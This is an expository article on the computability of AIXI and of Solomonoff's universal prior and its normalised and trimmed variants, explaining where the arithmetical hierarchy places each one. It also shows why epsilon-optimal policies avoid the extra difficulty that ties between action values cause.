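# Computable approximations of AIXI and the effect of replacing its universal prior

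## What AIXI is and what it means to compute it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it as AIξ in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and set out the full theory in a 2005 book. The definition combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows the correct probabilities for how its environment will behave. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives a way to predict data when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter replaced the known probabilities in decision theory with Solomonoff's predictor.

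AIXI is Hutter's proposal for a precise definition of the problem that artificial intelligence is supposed to solve, and no computer program can carry it out. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the driver's problem is itself hard to define. AIXI's uncomputability has several sources, some of which disappear after small changes to the definition. Finding these sources requires examining each part of the definition and using a scale that ranks uncomputable things by how far they are from computable.

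### The agent and its environment

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle t the agent picks an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

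The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function that maps every possible history to the next action. Because a policy determines everything the agent does, the literature mostly uses "policy" and "agent" interchangeably. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept.

Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs through rewards, assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision. Hutter's framework is more permissive, since the next percept may depend on the entire history and an environment may contain traps that no later action can escape. Its one restriction is that agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts, which Leike calls the dualistic model. This model is accurate for a program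 that plays chess but less so for a machine in the physical world, whose processor is part of the environment.

An agent that runs forever may collect infinite reward under many different policies, in which case total reward cannot be used to rank them. A discount function solves this by giving each cycle t a nonnegative weight γ(t), with all the weights adding up to a finite number. The agent then maximises the weighted sum of rewards. Let Γₜ be the total weight from cycle t onwards. The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is the smallest number of cycles h for which Γₜ₊ₕ / Γₜ ≤ ε. After that many cycles, at most a fraction ε of Γₜ remains.

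The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γ(t) = γᵗ for a constant γ below 1. The effective horizon is then the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this is 459 cycles, whatever the agent's age. With γ(t) = 1/t² the horizon for the same ε is about 99t, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. A finite lifetime of m cycles also fits the definition, with every weight after cycle m set to zero. The effective horizon is very useful for computation because it turns an endless planning problem into a finite one. Since no reward exceeds 1, an agent that ignores everything beyond the horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε.

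### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose for now that the agent only watches. It has seen a string x of symbols and needs a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's method uses a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. The version that matters here writes its output one symbol at a time and never erases any of it. Feed this machine with the results of fair coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

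M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which the output of U begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the probability that |p| coin flips produce p. A program enters the sum only if no shorter initial part of it already produces x. Shorter programs, which represent simpler explanations, get more weight, but every program in the sum gets some. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, so M gives it a high probability. M gives a typical string of a million coin flips a tiny probability because no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The predicted probability that a comes next after x is M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

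M is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print five symbols and then run forever without printing a sixth. Such a program adds to the probability of its five-symbol string x but not to that of any continuation, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure, which is a function ν from strings to numbers between 0 and 1 with ν(x) ≥ Σₐ ν(xa) for every string x, where the sum runs over all possible next symbols a. If equality always holds and the empty string has probability 1, then ν is a measure. No general procedure can determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again, which causes several problems later.

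There is an equivalent way to write M. As Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, explain, M is also a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those whose values a program can approximate from below. From this follows the property called dominance. For each such semimeasure ν there is a constant w(ν) > 0 with

M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) for all strings x.

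The constant stays the same however long x becomes. It is roughly 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that specifies ν.

Dominance is what makes M a good predictor, and the argument is short. Let a computable measure μ generate a sequence of bits. By dominance, the ratio μ(x) / M(x) never exceeds 2^K(μ), so its natural logarithm never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. The expected value of that logarithm is also a sum over time steps. Each step contributes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one forecast lies from another, between the forecasts of μ and M for the next bit. An inequality due to Pinsker states that the squared difference between two such forecasts is at most half their divergence. Adding up over all steps gives Solomonoff's convergence bound:

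Σₜ E[(M(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))²] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2 = K(μ) ln √2,

where x is the string before step t and E is the expectation under μ. (Leike and Hutter print the bound with the squared errors for all symbols added together. With two symbols the argument above then gives K(μ) ln 2, which is twice as much.)

The right side is a fixed number, even though the left side covers infinitely many predictions. If 100 bits suffice to describe the source, the total expected squared error stays below 35 for all time, so the expected squared error exceeds 0.01 at fewer than 3,500 steps. For a deterministic sequence generated by some program p, Leike shows that a predictor that always picks the most probable symbol under M makes at most about 1.4 |p| mistakes.

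The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Leike points out that M's probability for the correct next symbol of a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. K(μ) also depends on the choice of the universal machine U. Changing U changes K(μ) by at most a constant, but that constant can be large.

### From prediction to action

AIXI needs a counterpart of M for environments that respond to actions. Consider the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below when it has the agent's actions as input. The percepts at time t may depend on actions up to t, never on later ones. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum of these environments:

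ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions), with w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. Like M, the mixture ξ dominates every environment ν in its class, with constant w(ν). The class contains every computable environment, deterministic or random, so the assumption that it contains the true environment is weak. Leike argues that this assumption probably holds for the physical universe, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable in their current form.

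The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is the expected discounted reward from that point on, divided by Γₜ so that it lies between 0 and 1. It satisfies a recursion. With a = π(h) as the next action,

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · (γ(t) · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(hae)),

where the sum runs over possible percepts e, r is the reward in e, and hae is the history one cycle later. For the best possible value V\*, take the maximum over all actions at each cycle instead of the action that π prescribes. The calculation then alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts, cycle after cycle.

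A policy is optimal in ν if it attains V\* after every history. Three optimal policies have names:

- **AIMU** is optimal in a known computable environment μ, which is a measure.
- **AINU** is optimal in a known environment ν from the whole class, which may be a semimeasure.
- **AIXI** is optimal in the universal mixture ξ.

Because ξ is lower semicomputable, it belongs to the class it mixes. AIXI is therefore a special case of AINU, and an agent that learns about an unknown world is formally planning in one known, extremely complicated world. AIXI is not a special case of AIMU, because under ξ, as under M, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than one.

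A small example shows how learning results from the planning calculation. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, with descriptions of 2 and 5 bits and therefore prior weights of 1/4 and 1/32. At first, both environments show the agent one bit per cycle and give no reward, whatever the agent does. The bit is a fair coin flip in A and always 1 in B. After this warm-up, a single cycle offers a reward. In A, the action "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, and in B these rewards are swapped.

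The posterior weight of an environment is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the observed percepts, divided by the sum of these products for both environments. The ξ-value of an action is the posterior-weighted average of its values in A and B. The numbers below are for a warm-up in which every bit was a 1.

| Length of warm-up | Weight of A | Weight of B | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | Best action |
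|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cycles | 8/9 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1/9 | left |
| 3 cycles | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either |
| 5 cycles | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | right |

In the middle row, for example, A has 1/4 · 1/8 = 1/32 and B has 1/32 · 1 = 1/32, so they are tied. A single 0 would have ruled B out permanently. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI's learning in this way, as the elimination of machines that have become inconsistent with the history.

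Now suppose two equally weighted rewards follow the three ones. If the agent goes left first, the reward reveals which environment it is in. If the reward is 1, the environment is A, and going left again earns another 1. If the reward is 0, the environment is B, and going right earns 1 in the next cycle. The expected total is ½ · 2 + ½ · 1 = 1.5, which gives a value of 0.75 after division by the total weight of 2. An agent that went left twice regardless would have a value of 0.5, and one that knew its environment would have a value of 1. An action's value therefore includes the benefit of the information it brings, without any separate rule for exploration. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI can still explore too little to overcome the bias of its prior.

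All the numbers in the example are exact fractions, so the tie in the middle row is easy to see. AIXI mixes infinitely many environments, and a program can only approximate their probabilities. How a program chooses between left and right then depends on what kind of approximation is available.

### Levels of computability

A function is computable if some program, given the input and a desired accuracy, always stops with an answer of that accuracy. The classic example of an uncomputable function is the halting function h, where h(p) = 1 if program p eventually halts and h(p) = 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program computes h.

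A program can still approximate h. It runs p for k steps, then outputs 1 if p has halted and 0 if it has not. As k grows, this output, written φ(p, k), either stays at 0 or changes to 1 once and remains there, so it eventually equals h(p). A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it in this way, with values that never exceed the true value and rise towards it. An output of 1 is final, but a 0 might still change after any number of steps, because p might halt at the next one.

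The approximations φ(p, k) converge, but no program can compute in general how close they are to the limit. Suppose a computable function T gave, for each program p, a number of steps after which φ(p, k) no longer changes. Then anyone could decide whether p halts by running it for T(p) steps, which contradicts Turing's theorem. Nor can a program compute, alongside each output, a margin of error that shrinks to zero, because it could then decide whether p halts by waiting until the margin fell below one half and rounding the output to 0 or 1.

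A function f is limit computable if there is a computable φ with φ(x, k) → f(x) as k grows, where the approximations may go up as well as down. One example is the question of whether exactly one of two programs halts. The provisional answer is "no" at first, changes to "yes" when one program halts, and returns to "no" if the other halts too. The answer changes at most twice, but neither the first "no" nor the "yes" is certain to be final. Leike and Hutter compare φ to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for a preliminary answer. If it has run long enough, the answer is close to correct, but nobody knows how long is enough. M is lower semicomputable, and its predictions are limit computable because each is a ratio of two values that can be approximated from below.

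The arithmetical hierarchy extends this scale by counting quantifiers. The statement "p halts" has the form "there exists a k such that p halts within k steps", and a program can check everything after the quantifier. Σ1 is the class of sets that can be defined by a statement of this form, with a single "there exists". Π1 is the class defined with a single "for all" instead, and it includes the set of programs that never halt. Two alternating quantifiers give Σ2 if "there exists" comes first and Π2 if "for all" does, and so on. A set belongs to Δn if it is in both Σn and Πn. A real-valued function f belongs to the same classes as the set of pairs (x, q) with q rational and f(x) > q.

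| Level | Example of a question | What a program can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1, computable | Does p halt within 1,000 steps? | a final answer |
| Σ1, lower semicomputable | Does p halt? | a final "yes", but no final "no" in general |
| Δ2, limit computable | Does exactly one of p and q halt? | answers that settle at an unknown time |
| Π2 | Does p halt on every input? | no procedure whose answers always settle correctly |

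Δ2 is the highest level that ordinary programs can approach. Anything above it requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) make Δ2 the minimum standard for an ideal agent, arguing that a definition no program can approximate is useless as a guide to practical research. This standard is a stipulation, and it is lenient because an anytime algorithm for a limit-computable agent may run arbitrarily long before its answers are useful. Even so, the standard is hard for AIXI to meet. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter's later analysis guarantees only Δ3 for the exactly optimal agent.

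One way to ask for less is to accept actions that are nearly the best. A policy π is ε-optimal in an environment ν if

V\*(h) − V(h) < ε for every history h,

where V is the value of π in ν and V\* is the best possible value there. With ε = 0.01, an agent may take an action worth 0.695 when another is worth 0.700, provided that its later choices do not bring the total loss up to 0.01. The words "every history" are a real demand. Leike points out that a policy within ε of the optimum in the first cycle can be further away from it later on. A disastrous plan for a situation with probability 0.001 costs at most 0.001 in value at the start, but it may cost everything once the agent is in that situation.

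## How hard the Solomonoff prior is to compute

Every value in AIXI's planning calculation depends on probabilities from its prior, so we look there first for the source of uncomputability. Solomonoff's prior M is easier to analyse than the universal mixture ξ because it involves no actions, and the two behave alike in terms of computability.

### Approximating M from below

An algorithm can approximate M(x) in stages. In stage k, it runs every program of at most k bits for k steps. It then computes φ(x, k), the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every program p that has printed x by then, with the same rule against double counting as in the definition of M. Any program that prints x does so after finitely many steps, so its weight enters the sum at some stage and stays there. The stages are necessary because an algorithm that ran the programs one after another would never get past the first one that runs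 forever without printing x.

Suppose that programs of 3, 5 and 6 bits have printed x so far. Then M(x) is at least 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 11/64, and running programs for longer can't lower this bound. If programs with a total weight of 1/2 have printed something that contradicts x, they can never contribute to M(x), so M(x) is at most 1/2. The remaining 21/64 belongs to programs that have not yet printed enough to match or contradict x. Some of them never will, and no general procedure can identify them, so the two bounds may never meet.

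If M were a measure, it would be computable. Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) give a short proof that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. For a measure, the probabilities of all strings of a fixed length add up to 1. A program can therefore raise its lower bounds on these probabilities until they add up to more than 1 − ε, at which point each bound is within ε of the true value. The proof doesn't apply to M because the total of M over all strings of a given length shrinks by an unknown amount as the length grows.

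### Why predictions are only limit computable

The estimates of M(xa) and M(x) both rise from stage to stage, but their ratio, the estimate of the prediction M(a | x), can rise or fall. Suppose programs with a total weight of 1/4 have printed x, and half of that weight belongs to programs that went on to print a 1. The estimate of M(1 | x) is then 1/2. If another program of weight 1/4 now prints x, the estimate drops to 1/4. If that program then prints a 1, the estimate rises to 3/4.

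These estimates do converge. Some program prints x, so M(x) is positive, and the ratio of the estimates approaches the ratio of their limits. Conditional M is therefore limit computable (Δ2). Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that successive estimates of M(x) never get less accurate, but a later estimate of M(1 | x) can be less accurate than an earlier one. In the example, if the true value is 1/2, the first estimate was correct and the next two were wrong.

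So far this shows only that one particular method has these weaknesses. Two diagonal arguments show that no other method avoids them.

### No computable predictor is universal

Suppose that M were computable. Its conditional probabilities would be computable too, and a program could use them to build a sequence z₁z₂z₃… that defies every prediction:

zₜ = 0 if M(1 | z₁…zₜ₋₁) > ½, and zₜ = 1 otherwise.

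Each symbol has a conditional probability of at most ½ under M, and multiplying these probabilities gives M(z₁…zₜ) ≤ 2^(−t). The sequence is computable by assumption, so some computable measure μ gives it probability 1. By dominance, M(z₁…zₜ) ≥ w(μ) for every t, where w(μ) is a fixed positive number. If w(μ) is 2^(−100), for example, the two inequalities contradict each other from t = 101 onwards. M is therefore not computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the proof in this form.

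The definition of z needs a small correction, because a program that can compute a probability to any desired accuracy still cannot always determine whether it is exactly ½. Instead, the program can compute both conditional probabilities to within 0.05 and choose the symbol with the lower estimate. That symbol's true probability is at most 0.6, so M(z₁…zₜ) ≤ 0.6ᵗ, which also tends to zero.

The construction works against any computable predictor, since a program that can compute the predictions can also compute a sequence that contradicts them. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) emphasises that it applies equally to computable approximations of M. Anyone who uses M in practice has to stop improving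 the estimates at some stage. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which fails to learn at least one computable sequence. Leike and Hutter use a related construction to show that AIXI is not computable.

The diagonal argument also explains why M includes programs that stop printing. A mixture of only the computable measures would assign no probability to such programs and still dominate every computable measure, but it cannot be computable, as Solomonoff noted in 1964. No program can even list all the computable measures without also listing some faulty candidates. A program can easily list every lower semicomputable semimeasure, because it only has to list every machine, including the faulty ones. M, the mixture over this larger class, can therefore belong to the class itself. Leonid Levin's dissertation, available in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic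 Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), gives the lack of a universal computable measure as one reason for introducing semicomputable ones.

### Sterkenburg's proof for conditional M

Unlike M, conditional M cannot be approximated from below. The first diagonal argument does not prove this, because it requires deciding at every step whether M(1 | x) is above or below ½, and a lower bound of 0.3, for example, is consistent with either. Sterkenburg found a proof that needs only lower bounds.

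If a program can approximate M(1 | x) from below for every x, a second program can use it to build an infinite binary sequence. The second program starts with the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, and improves the lower bounds for all of them in parallel until one bound exceeds ½. It writes down that string and adds a 0. It then extends everything written so far by one or more 1s, searching in the same way for an extension after which the probability of another 1 exceeds ½. It writes down this extension, adds another 0, and repeats the search forever.

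Each search succeeds because the text written so far, followed by 1s forever, is a computable sequence, and M's probability for the correct next symbol of any computable sequence approaches 1. After enough 1s, M's probability for another 1 therefore exceeds ½, and the lower bound eventually shows this. The complete sequence is also computable, because a program produces it, so M's probability for its correct next symbol must approach 1 too. But the sequence contains infinitely many 0s, and M gave each of them a probability below ½, which is a contradiction.

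Conditional M cannot be approximated from above either. If it could, a program could approximate M(x) from both sides, since M(x) is the probability of x given the empty string, and M would be computable. Conditional M is therefore in Δ2 but in neither Σ1 nor Π1.

Leike and Hutter's original proof was longer and relied on the fact that, for some infinite sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before it, M's probability for these repetitions does not converge to 1. Such sequences are uncomputable, so this does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem, but it shows that M can fail to learn a very simple rule when the rest of the data is uncomputable. If conditional M were lower semicomputable, one could define a lower semicomputable semimeasure that copies M's predictions for the odd-numbered symbols and gives every repetition probability 1. M would dominate this semimeasure and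 so would have to learn the rule, which contradicts the fact above.

The difficulty comes from defining the conditional probability as a ratio. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) instead constructs a conditional probability directly, for pairs of separate finite strings. It is lower semicomputable and dominates every other lower semicomputable conditional probability up to a constant factor. This would be a weak guarantee for a predictor, because the constant applies separately to each prediction. With a constant of 0.01, the predictor is only guaranteed to give the correct next symbol at least 1% of the probability that the best competitor gives it, however much data there is. For M, the constant applies once to the whole sequence, which is why M's total error stays bounded.

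### Normalising M

Suppose M(x) = 0.40, M(x0) = 0.08 and M(x1) = 0.24. The next bit is then 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.6. These probabilities sum to 0.8 instead of 1, which is possible because M is a semimeasure. One interpretation is that the missing 0.2 is the probability that the world ends at this point. Sterkenburg objects that if binary sequences can encode anything, they can also encode such an ending.

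Solomonoff removed the gap by rescaling the predictions at every step. His normalised version M_norm gives the empty string probability 1 and continues with

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / Σ_b M(xb),

where the sum runs over all possible next symbols b. In the example the predictions become 0.25 and 0.75. Their ratio is still 1 to 3, but now they add up to 1, so M_norm is a measure. It is also at least as large as M for every string, since each step divides by a sum that is no larger than M(x). M_norm therefore dominates everything that M dominates, with the same constants, and Solomonoff's convergence bound still holds.

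After normalization, a program can no longer approximate the probability of a string from below. M_norm is limit computable because it is built from sums, products and ratios of lower semicomputable numbers. If it were also lower semicomputable, it would be computable by Gács's argument about totals, and the diagonal argument rules that out. For the same reason, it can't be approximated from above. Prediction stays at the same level of computability, because the conditional probabilities of M were already only limit computable.

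M_norm is not in the class of semimeasures that M mixes. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts a limit-computable measure should not mix all limit-computable measures instead. Such a mixture would dominate far more hypotheses, but it would not be limit computable itself. With a halting oracle, the first diagonal argument works against limit-computable predictors just as it does against computable ones. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal proofs can be repeated at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

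### Removing the programs that stop

Normalisation compensates for the lost probability after the fact. A more thorough remedy is to exclude every program that prints only a finite string. The result is the measure mixture, which Gács introduced in 1983:

M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy) as n → ∞, where the sum runs over all strings y of length n.

A program that prints ten symbols and then stops contributes nothing to the probability of any longer string, so it drops out of the sum once xy has more than ten symbols. Only programs that print forever remain in the limit. M̄ loses no further probability as strings get longer, but its value on the empty string is less than 1, because that value is the probability that the universal machine prints forever when fed with coin flips. Dividing M̄ by this value gives the normalised measure mixture M̄_norm.

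*Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) studies the same operation for semimeasures in general. In one of its examples, each string of length n has probability ½ · 2^(−n) + ½ · 4^(−n). There are 2ⁿ such strings, so their total probability is 1 for n = 0, 0.75 for n = 1 and 0.625 for n = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows. Removing the probability that is lost as n grows leaves ½ · 2^(−n) for each string, and dividing by ½ gives the probabilities of fair coin flips.

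Trimming M to M̄ does not harm its ability to learn computable measures. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that M̄ is the largest function below M that loses no probability from one length to the next. If μ is a computable measure, then w(μ) · μ also loses no probability and lies below M, so M̄ is at least as large. M̄ therefore dominates every computable measure with the same constants as M. It gives positive probability to each computable infinite sequence and to no uncomputable one. No computable measure gives positive probability to all computable sequences, by another form of the diagonal argument.

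### Why the measure mixture is harder

For a fixed x, the sums in the definition of M̄ fall as n grows, because more programs have stopped, and M̄(x) is their limit. A program can approximate each sum only from below. M̄(x) ≥ q therefore holds if, for every length n and every margin δ > 0, there exists a stage k at which the lower bound for the n-th sum exceeds q − δ. This condition is a "for all" followed by a "there exists", which puts M̄ in Π2. (Leike's version has > in place of ≥, which matters only when M̄(x) is exactly q.) Equivalently, a program with a halting oracle can compute each sum and approximate M̄(x) from above.

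To show that the oracle is necessary, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which M̄ would answer questions that no ordinary program can settle even in the limit. Let A be the set of all n for which program number n halts on every input. (Their proof works with any set in Π2 that is not in Δ2.) For each n they define a program pₙ:

1. Print n + 1 ones followed by a zero.
2. Run program number n on input 0. If it halts, print another zero.
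3. Do the same for inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, always waiting for one run to halt before starting the next.

If n is in A, pₙ prints zeros forever. Otherwise, program number n fails to halt on some input, and pₙ gets stuck there after printing only a finite string. So pₙ contributes to M̄ exactly when n is in A. Watching pₙ cannot settle whether n is in A, because pₙ may print another zero after a long silence, or get stuck after any number of zeros.

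The new machine U′ runs pₙ if its input begins with n + 1 ones and a zero. If the input begins with 00, U′ runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine U. If it begins with 01, U′ does the same but swaps all zeros and ones in the output. U′ is universal because it can run every program of U with the two bits 00 added to the front.

The measure mixture of U′ can assign different probabilities to two mirror-image strings, n + 1 ones followed by a zero and n + 1 zeros followed by a one. Programs that begin with 00 or 01 contribute equally to both, since one group produces the mirror images of the other group's outputs. Only pₙ, whose code on U′ has n + 2 bits, can make the probabilities differ. The first string is therefore more probable by exactly 2^(−n−2) if n is in A, and otherwise the two are equally probable. For n = 3 the difference is either 1/32 or 0.

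If M̄ were limit computable, the estimated difference would converge to one of these two values. It would eventually stay on the correct side of the midpoint (1/64 in the example), which would determine whether n is in A. A would then be in Δ2, which it is not. Therefore, M̄ is not limit computable on U′.

This lower bound is proved only for specially built machines such as U′. Dominance does not extend the bound to other universal machines, because dominance relates their priors only up to a constant factor, while the proof depends on exact differences between probabilities. To show how much information trimming can encode, Bienvenu and colleagues construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure, different from M, whose trimmed version gives each string of length n the probability α · 2^(−n), where the binary digits of α record which programs halt on every input. This trimmed semimeasure is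 very hard to compute only because of α, which cancels out in every prediction, so its predictions are trivial, with each next symbol a fair coin flip.

Normalising the measure mixture M̄ of U′ does not make it limit computable. Normalising multiplies all probabilities by a constant greater than 1, so the difference between the two mirror-image strings grows when n is in A and stays zero when it is not. The normalised mixture M̄_norm is in Δ3, which means that a program with a halting oracle can approximate it with answers that eventually settle. Such a program cannot approximate it from one side, by Gács's argument applied with the oracle, because M̄_norm is a measure. The conditional probabilities of M̄ are at least as hard to compute, because conditioning M̄ on the empty string gives M̄_norm.

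| Version | Treatment of programs that stop | Probability of a string | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | included, so probability is lost | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| M_norm | included, with predictions rescaled at each step | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| M̄ | excluded, so the total is below 1 | Π2, not Δ2 (on U′) | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 (on U′) |
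| M̄_norm | excluded, with the total rescaled to 1 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 (on U′) | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 (on U′) |

M and M_norm are acceptable priors under Leike and Hutter's minimum standard for an ideal agent, but the two measure mixtures on U′ are not. AIXI's universal mixture ξ, like M, includes hypotheses that may stop producing output, and a program can approximate ξ's conditional probabilities in the limit.

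## Why near-optimal actions are easier to compute than optimal ones

To act like AIXI, a program that approximates the probabilities of ξ in the limit must also turn those probabilities into a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value. Approximating the values is no harder than approximating the probabilities. Picking the best action is harder, but only because two actions can have exactly the same value.

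### The value of an action

Let h be a history that ends just before cycle t, and let ν(h) be the probability of its percepts given its actions. Multiplying the recursion for the best possible value by ν(h) · Γₜ turns it into a fraction:

V\*(h) = N(h) / (ν(h) · Γₜ), with N(h) = maxₐ Σₑ [γ(t) · r · ν(hae) + N(hae)].

A program can approximate N(h) by planning only up to some cycle m, counting later rewards as zero, and using its current lower bounds for ν. At each stage it improves the bounds and increases m. Because no reward is negative, neither change can lower the result. N(h) is therefore lower semicomputable, and so is the denominator. Leike and Hutter point out that this makes V\* limit computable for every history h with positive probability, which under ξ includes all histories.

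Like the conditional probabilities of M, the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose only the next reward counts, and environments with a total weight of 0.20 have reproduced the history so far. The numerator is 0.10 for "left" and 0.08 for "right", so the estimated values are 0.50 and 0.40. Then another environment, with a weight of 0.05, is found to reproduce the history, and it gives a reward of 1 for "right" and 0 for "left". The estimates become 0.10/0.25 = 0.40 for "left" and 0.13/0.25 = 0.52 for "right". "Right" now has the higher estimate, although neither numerator has fallen.

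This proof is short because rewards are nonnegative, but the values would be limit computable even without that assumption. If rewards lay between −1 and 1, those after cycle m would change the numerator by at most Γₘ₊₁, which tends to zero, so the estimates would still converge. Values are therefore no harder to compute than predictions, even with an infinite future.

### Exact ties

Suppose a program always picks the action with the highest current estimate of its value. If "left" is worth more than "right", the estimate for "left" eventually stays higher and the program settles on "left". If the two are worth exactly the same, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing forever, so the program may never settle on one, even though either would be correct.

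Testing for ties does not help, because no program can make guesses about whether two actions tie that always settle on the correct answer. Let "left" be worth ½, and take any program p. Let "right" be worth ½ if p halts on every number, and ½ − 2^(−i−1) otherwise, where i is the smallest number on which p fails to halt. A program can approximate this value from below by running p on 0, 1, 2 and so on, raising its estimate from 0 to 1/4 when p halts on 0, to 3/8 when p has also halted on 1, and so on. The two actions tie exactly if p halts on every number, which is a Π2 question that no program can decide in the limit.

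In this example an agent could always go left, which is optimal whether or not there is a tie. No such shortcut works in general. Suppose a method watches the rising estimates for two actions and names one of the actions at every stage. An opponent can produce the estimates in response to what the method does:

1. Both actions start at 0.40. If the method names "left", the opponent raises "right" to 0.50.
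2. If the method switches to "right", the opponent raises "left" to 0.55.
3. If the method switches back, the opponent raises "right" to 0.575, and so on, with each lead half as large as the one before.

If the method stops switching, it has settled on the worse action. If it switches forever, both values converge to 0.60, so the actions are equally good but the method never settles on either. When the method is a program, the opponent can also be a program, so the two values have ordinary computable approximations from below.

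An agent with a halting oracle can solve the problem. "Right" is worth more than "left" if, for some margin δ > 0 and some stage K, the estimate for "right" is ahead by at least δ at every stage after K. For any given δ and K, a program can search for a later stage that breaks this condition, and the oracle can determine whether that search ever halts. The agent starts with "left" as its answer and checks all pairs of δ and K in turn. If it finds a pair that meets the condition, it changes its answer to "right" permanently. With n actions, the same method takes at most n − 1 changes.

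A program with a halting oracle can therefore approximate an optimal policy through guesses that eventually stop changing, which puts the policy in Δ3. More generally, Leike and Hutter state that for every n, if V\* is in Δn, there is an optimal policy in Δn+1. This result applies to AINU in any environment of Hutter's class, and so to AIXI. It is an upper bound, although they also construct an environment in which an agent with a fixed tie-breaking rule has to answer Π2 questions.

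Any policy in Σn or Πn is also in Δn, because a policy assigns exactly one action to each history. A program that can confirm the correct action can therefore also rule out all the others.

A finite lifetime does not remove the tie problem either. For any fixed lifetime m, AIXI is technically computable, because only finitely many histories matter and a program could store the right action for each in a table. But this does not provide a way to find the table. In their 2015 paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime as an input and ask for a single method that works for all lifetimes. The bound for the optimal policy is then Δ3 again.

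### Accepting a small loss

Leike and Hutter consider it a waste of resources to check whether two actions have exactly the same value, since a slightly worse action is usually good enough. An agent that accepts a small loss ε can keep its current choice of action until the estimated value of another action exceeds that of the current one by more than ε/2.

This rule always settles on an action. From some stage on, all the estimates stay within ε/8 of their limits. Each later switch raises the true value of the chosen action by more than ε/4, and since values lie between 0 and 1, only finitely many such switches can occur. After the last switch, no other action's estimate exceeds the final action's by more than ε/2, so the final action is at most ε/2 worse than the best one. Against the opponent described above, an agent with ε = 0.02 switches four times, at leads of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and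 0.0125. It ignores the next lead, 0.00625, because it is below ε/2 = 0.01.

Leike and Hutter use a slightly different construction, which rounds the values to multiples of ε/2 and breaks any resulting ties with a fixed order of preference among actions. They prove that if V\* is in Δn, then some ε-optimal policy is also in Δn. Allowing a loss of up to ε therefore avoids the extra level of the arithmetical hierarchy that ties had added. As a result, AIXI has an ε-optimal version that is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon, and this version meets their minimum standard for an ideal agent. Leike notes that the result holds for any prior over environments, provided a program can approximate the prior from below.

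The result for AIXI depends on how the class of environments is defined. Hutter's class requires only that a program can approximate the probability of a whole sequence of percepts from below. One could instead require this of the conditional probability of each next percept. Leike and Hutter observe that nothing would change for AINU, but the mixture over the new class would no longer meet that class's requirement. M's conditional probabilities cannot be approximated from below either.

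### How small losses add up

An ε-optimal policy must keep its total loss below ε after every history. Both constructions above limit only the loss from a single choice, as do the 2015 and 2017 versions of Leike and Hutter's proof and the proof in Leike's thesis. The published proofs do not include the check and repair that follow.

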